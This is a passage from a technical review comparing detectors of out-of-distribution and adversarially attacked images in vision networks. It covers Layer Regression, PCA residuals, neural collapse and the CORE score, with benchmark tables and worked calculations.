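For the ResNet-50 detector of Mumcu and Yilmaz, the joined vector would have 8,330 + 2,048 = 10,378 entries, and its covariance matrix would have about 54 million distinct entries. Many of the low-variance directions would involve only early features. That could help against attacks that already alter the early layers, like those of Siddiqui and Breuel, because a prediction residual does not measure how unusual the early features are. But a plain joint residual adds up the variation in all these directions, which could hide a mismatch between layers. Joint PCA is also linear, whereas the perceptron in Layer Regression can learn nonlinear relations.

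Seleznova and colleagues prove two theorems about when such a detector can work. The first applies when normal feature vectors always stay within a subspace and features change continuously with the input. Any input whose vector has a part outside that subspace is then certainly OOD. The second theorem gives a necessary condition, that the feature vectors of normal inputs must not span every direction that any input can reach. The perfect regressor violates this condition in the linear case. If the joined vector contains a whole early layer, and the steps from there to the deep features are linear, every possible input satisfies the same relation, including anomalies.

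Published tests cover parts of this idea. Fang and colleagues applied kernel PCA after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 and obtained AUROCs of 0.679, 0.683, 0.805 and 0.910. Early features are thus weak evidence of unfamiliar content on their own, but the test did not combine them with deep ones. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports that the path an image's representation takes through the layers improves OOD detection beyond what the final features achieve, by an amount that depends on the network's architecture and on how the OOD images differ from the training data.

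## Comparisons across network architectures

Layer Regression's published scores are for adversarial inputs, while projection detectors have mostly been tested on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. No published study seems to have compared a detector that predicts deep features from early ones with projection detectors, using the same networks and OOD images.

### The missing direct comparison

The closest available comparison is in *A Few Large Shifts*, which predicts in the opposite direction, from the last layer to earlier ones. It tests its detector and distance-based detectors on the same networks, but only for detecting adversarial attacks, and it doesn't include a projection detector. Its reconstruction score multiplies the logarithm of the average error by a factor that grows when the error is concentrated in a few layers. The table's AUROCs for the paper's detector use only this score.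 LID was trained on different attacks from those in the test.

| Network and attack | Reconstruction score | Deep k-nearest neighbours | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10), FGSM | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.711 |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10), PGD | 0.969 | 0.512 | 0.613 |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10), Square | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.662 |
| DenseNet-121 (ImageNet), FGSM | 0.943 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| DenseNet-121 (ImageNet), PGD | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.526 |

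The reconstruction score ranks first in every row. Its weakest result is against Square, an attack that searches by trial and error instead of following gradients. These results support using relations between layers to detect attacks, but they don't show how the same score would rank on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

Published AUROCs for adversarial attacks and for natural out-of-distribution (OOD) images can't be combined into one ranking of detectors. An AUROC depends on the anomalous inputs as much as on the detector. Increasing the attack strength, ε, can make attacks easier to detect, so a detector's place in a joint ranking would depend on the ε chosen. The order of two detectors can also reverse, as it does for Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence on ImageNet between PGD attacks and natural OOD images. Layer Regression's average of 0.97 on attacked ImageNet images and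 kernel PCA's 0.910 on OOD images, both with a ResNet-50, therefore don't show which method is better at detecting either kind of input.

### Twenty scores on two kinds of network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 scores, including projection scores, on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Each network had separate versions for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes), and a variant of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20.

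The OOD datasets fall into three groups, near, mid and far, by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. For the CIFAR-10 networks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near, house numbers and two scene collections are mid, and textures and the Places365 scenes are far.

Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, one accepts inputs in order of confidence and, at each stage, notes what share of all inputs are wrongly accepted. AUGRC is the average of these shares. In the OOD tests every OOD input counts as a failure, and the ID inputs include only those the network classified correctly. If π is the share of OOD inputs, it follows that

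AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2.

Within one test, a lower AUGRC always means a higher AUROC. The published AUGRC values are in thousandths, so with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a difference of 10 corresponds to a difference of 0.04 in AUROC.

Averages over such different datasets can be misleading, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores from best to worst within each block, such as one training run on one dataset. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed more than expected by chance. They then compared the scores in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons, and looked for groups in which no two members differed significantly. The leading group is the "top clique".

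Two scores being in the same clique means only that the test found no difference between them. The worked example ranks six scores by how well they find a CIFAR-10 network's mistakes. A learned confidence score (average rank 2.20) is tied with both an entropy-like score called GEN (1.67) and softmax confidence (3.07), but those two are not tied with each other.

The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in the top cliques.

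| OOD inputs | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | No consistent leader; PCA and kernel PCA reconstruction error, ViM and others |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Subspace residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM is a prototype score, the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's row of weights. fDBD is a boundary score, the feature vector's average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by its distance from the mean of the training features. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training examples, and pNML estimates how easily the classifier could be refitted to give the input another label.

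The gap between methods can be large on convolutional networks. For one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against a scene collection, AUGRC was 175.9 for CTM, 190.6 for PCA reconstruction error and 213.9 for the subspace residual. The difference between CTM and the subspace residual corresponds to roughly 0.15 in AUROC.

The three-way split of the OOD data also affects which scores lead. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier merged the mid and far datasets, as *OpenOOD* does, eight scores tied for the lead on the CIFAR-100 transformer. When they kept them separate, kernel PCA led alone on the mid datasets, and the subspace residual and ViM led on the far ones.

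### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the pattern by neural collapse, which appears when a classifier trains for a long time. The feature vectors of each class move towards their class mean. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and spread as far apart as possible, so that with C classes the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). The rows of the final weight matrix line up with the class means, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

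They measured how closely each network matches this description. One measure compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. Another, self-duality, is the squared distance d between the weight matrix and the matrix of class means after scaling both to length 1. The table gives the cosine between the two matrices, 1 − d/2, because it is easier to read.

| Training data | Within-class variation, VGG-13 | Within-class variation, transformer | Cosine, VGG-13 | Cosine, transformer |
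|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0081 | 0.0120 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 0.0095 | 0.0152 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0079 | 0.0124 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0021 | 0.0372 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

On the three CIFAR tasks, the transformer's classes are only about one and a half times as loose as VGG-13's. The two networks differ more, and more consistently, in how their weights align with their class means. VGG-13's weights point almost exactly at the means, while the transformer's point well away from them.

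As a simplified example, suppose the weights of the predicted class point along (1, 0, 0) and normal features, after centring, vary only along the first two axes.

| Network and input | Centred features | Cosine with the weights | Subspace residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, ID | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Collapsed, OOD | (0.5, 0.4, 0) | 0.78 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, ID | (0.5, 0.8, 0) | 0.53 | 0 |
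| Fine-tuned, OOD | (0.6, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.62 | 0.7 |

In the collapsed network, the unfamiliar image lies between the class directions but in the same plane, so the cosine detects it and the residual does not. In the fine-tuned network, the cosine scores the unfamiliar image as more normal than the familiar one, while the residual separates them clearly.

The third axis represents what the transformer learned in pretraining. Learning ImageNet's thousand classes gives a network features for buildings and fabrics, and fine-tuning on ten kinds of animal and vehicle does not erase them. Normal images produce little activity in many of these feature directions, so a photograph of a building stands out there. VGG-13 was trained from scratch on the ten classes, so nothing in its training encouraged such features.

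This explanation concerns pretraining at least as much as architecture, and the comparison changes both at once. Separating their effects would also require a pretrained convolutional network and a transformer trained from scratch. The results of Seleznova and colleagues on pretrained networks, described earlier, suggest that pretraining matters.

Some of the more detailed explanations also seem to have been fitted to the results afterward. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute CTM's weakness on CIFAR-100 to a lack of tight clustering, but they measured slightly tighter classes for VGG-13 on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

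They tested the general link more formally by checking whether networks with similar collapse measurements also ranked the 20 scores similarly. The correlation was 0.59 for the transformer and between 0.31 and 0.68 for VGG-13, depending on the training method. They then trained a model on the VGG-13 results to predict which scores would perform best from the collapse measurements, and applied it to ResNet-18. Its shortlists were 0.4 to 1.2 thousandths of AUGRC worse than the best possible score, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 thousandths for always using CTM.

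The comparison favors the shortlists because it uses the best of about four to six scores from each, chosen after the results were known, whereas CTM is a single score. Measured in AUROC, the improvement is also at most about 0.01 if there are equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs.

### Filtering features by class

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used PCA to filter the features before applying other scores. Global filtering projects a feature vector onto the main directions of all normal data, while class-predicted filtering uses the main directions of the class the network predicted. They conclude that convolutional networks benefit from global filtering and fine-tuned transformers from class-predicted filtering.

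The detailed results only partly support the claim. The largest gain on VGG-13 came from class-predicted filtering, which improved PCA reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons, by an average of 0.0386. On the transformer, class-predicted filtering significantly improved three scores and global filtering significantly improved eight, although the gains from global filtering were mostly below 0.001. The claim holds better for some individual scores. On VGG-13, for example, global filtering improved CTM and class-predicted filtering made it worse.

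A large gain also did not guarantee a competitive detector. Global filtering improved Mahalanobis distance on VGG-13 by 24.1 thousandths, but the filtered detector was still not in any top clique.

### CORE: confidence and an orthogonal remainder

If prototype scores suit some networks and residual scores suit others, combining two kinds of evidence might work on all of them. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the feature vector z in relation to the class the network predicts. If w is that class's row of weights, then

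z∥ = (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥.

The component of z parallel to w determines the logit of the predicted class. The remainder is perpendicular to w and does not affect that logit. For example, if w = (2, 0, 0) and z = (3, 4, 0), the parallel component is (3, 0, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4, 0).

Yang and colleagues found that the remainders of normal images in one class tend to point in a similar direction. They compute a typical direction for each class by averaging the remainders of a few training images and scaling the result to length 1. A new image's membership score is the cosine between its remainder and the typical direction for its predicted class. If that direction is (0, 1, 0), the image above scores 1, while an image with features (3, 0, 4) scores 0 even though it has the same logit for the class.

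An ordinary subspace residual could miss the second image. If images of some other class normally vary along the third axis, PCA keeps that axis and leaves no residual. CORE detects the anomaly because it compares the image with what is normal for the predicted class. ViM, the projection method most similar to CORE, measures only the length of a residual, not its direction.

CORE standardizes the membership score and the energy score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal data, then adds them. Low totals mark anomalies. CORE needs only two extra dot products per image and, for a ResNet-50, about 8 MB of storage.

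Yang and colleagues tested CORE and 16 other scores on five networks: ResNet-18 and WideResNet-40-2 for CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B for ImageNet. Swin-B is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. For each network, the table gives each score's AUROC averaged over eight OOD datasets. The PCA and kernel PCA rows use feature vectors scaled to length 1, following Fang and colleagues. The Mahalanobis row also uses scaled vectors. ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour score.

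| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| PCA residual | 0.714 | 0.574 | 0.760 | 0.681 | 0.882 | 0.722 |
| Kernel PCA residual | 0.815 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.772 | 0.867 | 0.799 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
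| NNGuide | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.888 | 0.830 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| CORE, membership only | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.882 | 0.813 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

CORE has the best average, never falls far behind, and beats both of its parts on every network. Its individual wins are mostly narrow. On ResNet-50, it ties with the activation-shaping method SCALE in AUROC to three decimals. The tie depends on ImageNet-O, where CORE scores 0.929 and SCALE 0.824. The images in that dataset were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, which puts any score based on confidence at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, SCALE would lead by 0.873 to 0.858. On ViT-B/16, CORE is only 0.002 ahead of the scaled Mahalanobis distance and lets through slightly more OOD images than energy (an FPR95 of 61.8%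 against 60.7%). CORE leads clearly by both measures only on Swin-B.

The weak results of some competitors are also partly due to the experimental set-up. Yang and colleagues fitted every detector to the whole training set on CIFAR-100, but to only about 1% of the training images on ImageNet, or roughly 13 per class. A detector that needs many examples therefore appears to fail on the ImageNet networks, though fitting it to the full training set removes much of that failure.

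| Score | ResNet-50, 1% → 100% | ViT-B/16, 1% → 100% | Swin-B, 1% → 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.730 → 0.795 | 0.448 → 0.778 | 0.836 → 0.859 |
| ComboOOD | 0.767 → 0.824 | 0.712 → 0.837 | 0.817 → 0.899 |
| ViM | 0.824 → 0.830 | 0.774 → 0.781 | 0.896 → 0.904 |
| CORE | 0.867 → 0.875 | 0.843 → 0.851 | 0.907 → 0.910 |

CORE still performs best with the full data, and it has the advantage of being usable with 13 images per class. But ComboOOD's apparent sharp drop in performance on transformers was largely due to too few examples.

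### Why the two parts work together

Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail independently because the two parts of the vector are at right angles, but right angles alone do not guarantee independence. Energy uses the logits of all classes, so it also depends on the remainder, which affects every logit except that of the predicted class. For example, with class weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and features (2, 1), the first class is predicted and the second logit comes entirely from the remainder. The sizes of the two parts can also rise and fall together, even though the parts are at right angles.

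The measured correlations are better evidence. On normal images, the correlation between the two scores was at most 0.08 on ResNet-18 and both transformers, but 0.32 on ResNet-50 and 0.49 on WideResNet. Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's weaker ranking on WideResNet to the higher correlation there.

They also describe the sum as flagging an image if either score is abnormal, but a high score can offset a low one. An image two standard deviations above average in confidence and two below in membership gets a total of 0 and passes. A soft minimum comes closer to flagging images based on either score alone, and it did slightly worse (an average of 0.838 against 0.849).

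The link with neural collapse is plausible. In a completely collapsed network, the centred features of a class would lie exactly along its weights and leave no remainder. The fine-tuned transformers of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, whose weights point away from the class means, leave a large remainder. In all five networks, the average cosine was higher for normal images than for OOD images, by 0.05 to 0.09 on the convolutional networks, 0.27 on ViT-B/16 and 0.33 on Swin-B. A larger gap did not always mean better detection. Membership alone scored 0.843 on ResNet-50 but 0.823 on ViT-B/16, presumably because the cosines vary more on the transformer.

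In the same table, the PCA residual, a projection score, reached 0.882 on Swin-B, 0.760 on ResNet-50 and 0.681 on ViT-B/16, so projection scores are not always higher on transformers. Scores can also differ between tests of the same architecture. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 0.962 for ViM on a ViT-B/16 across OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, while Yang and colleagues' tests gave an average of 0.859 on the same architecture and datasets. Using more training images hardly changed ViM's results, so the difference probably comes from the trained weights.

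### What other layers add

All these scores use only the final features, but researchers have long suspected that other layers also contain useful evidence. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) reports that a single early layer, different for each network, separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs well. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) fits a probability model for each layer and class, then takes a weighted average of the layers' scores, with weights learned by logistic regression on a validation set.

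In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) measured how much hidden layers could improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They applied the energy formula to the outputs of every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which gives each input one score per layer. For each OOD dataset, they then measured how well the best hidden layer would perform if it were chosen knowing which inputs were OOD.

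That hypothetical choice outperformed the logits, but practical ways of combining the layers did not. These methods score the vector of layer energies by its Mahalanobis distance, its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data, or a small autoencoder's reconstruction error.

| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with the answers | 0.903 | 0.960 |
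| All layer energies, nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| All layer energies, autoencoder | 0.818 | 0.862 |
| All layer energies, Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |

In some hidden layers, OOD images had lower energy than normal ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction worked, which gave the best hidden layer a further advantage, since an engineer would have to guess both the layer and the direction. The best layer also depended on the type of anomaly. Late layers tended to be best for new kinds of object, and early layers were good at detecting blur, noise and other corruptions of familiar images.

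The Mahalanobis combination of layers scored 0.991 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.943 for the logits, but only 0.660 on CIFAR-100, where the logits scored 0.864. Adding layers can therefore make a detector worse when the extra layers mostly contribute variation unrelated to the anomaly.

Guglielmo and Masana also propose training the hidden layers to separate the energies of normal images from those of known OOD images. That would remove the need to pick a layer, but it requires OOD examples and retraining the network.

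### What this implies for predicting deep features

No experiment has tested how neural collapse affects a detector like Layer Regression, so what follows is inference. The closest published test of a relation between early and late layers on natural OOD images is Guglielmo and Masana's, which used the Mahalanobis distance of all layer energies. By the identity for joined features given earlier, this distance includes the error in linearly predicting the last energy from the earlier ones. The distance did poorly on near-OOD images. But a regressor on full features could do much better, because one number per layer is a very crude summary and the distance also includes how unusual the early energies are.

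Neural collapse suggests what such a regressor would learn. Suppose a network has collapsed completely, so that every normal image of class c has the deep features μ_c. Under squared error, the best prediction from early features v is the average of the class means, weighted by the probability p_c of each class given v:

f(v) = Σ p_c μ_c.

The regressor has then become a second classifier. If the centred class means have length R and are spread as neural collapse describes, and the network places the image at the mean of class k, the squared residual is

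R² · C/(C − 1) · [(1 − p_k)² + Σ p_c²],

where the sum runs over the other classes. The table works this out for ten classes. The regressor gives one class the stated probability and divides the rest evenly. The last column divides the squared residual by the squared length of the centred features.

| Input | Regressor's probabilities | Network's features | Squared residual | Divided by squared length |
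|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy normal image | 0.7 for the right class | Right class mean | 0.11 R² | 0.11 |
| Hard normal image | 0.3 for the right class | Right class mean | 0.60 R² | 0.60 |
| Attacked image | 0.7 for the right class | Wrong class mean | 1.59 R² | 1.59 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.1 for every class | A class mean | 1.00 R² | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar image, shorter features | 0.1 for every class | Halfway to a class mean | 0.25 R² | 1.00 |

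An attacked image stands out because the regressor's predicted features and the network's actual features correspond to different classes. An unfamiliar image with shorter features can score lower than a hard normal one. Shorter features are the more realistic case, since Guan and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to the mean. Dividing the error by the squared length of the features would correct the order, as it does for PCA. Layer Regression's unscaled error may therefore detect attacks very well but OOD images poorly on a strongly collapsed convolutional network.

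Training a separate regressor for each class and using the one for the class the network predicts could make attacks harder to detect, even though class-specific projections have been successful. In a collapsed network, a regressor trained only on dogs predicts the dog mean whatever the early features are. If an attack makes the network map a cat image to the dog mean, the residual would be zero.

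In networks that have collapsed less, such as fine-tuned transformers, the regressor has to predict more than the class, and the case for using it to detect unfamiliar images is stronger. A linear regressor's predictions stay within the directions along which normal deep features vary. If an unfamiliar image has features outside those directions, the prediction residual contains all of that outside part, including whatever PCA detects there. The prediction residual is therefore at least as long as the residual left by projecting onto all the normal directions.

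An unfamiliar image's effect on the prediction residual may be hard to see, because the residual also contains the regressor's ordinary errors. If these errors usually have length 2 and the image adds a component of length 0.7 at right angles to them, the squared length of the residual rises only from 4 to 4.49, which normal variation could easily hide. Covariance scaling, as in MaRS, would help reveal the signal. A more accurate regressor would also help, and should be easier to fit on a vision transformer than on a ResNet because the transformer's layers are more similar to one another.
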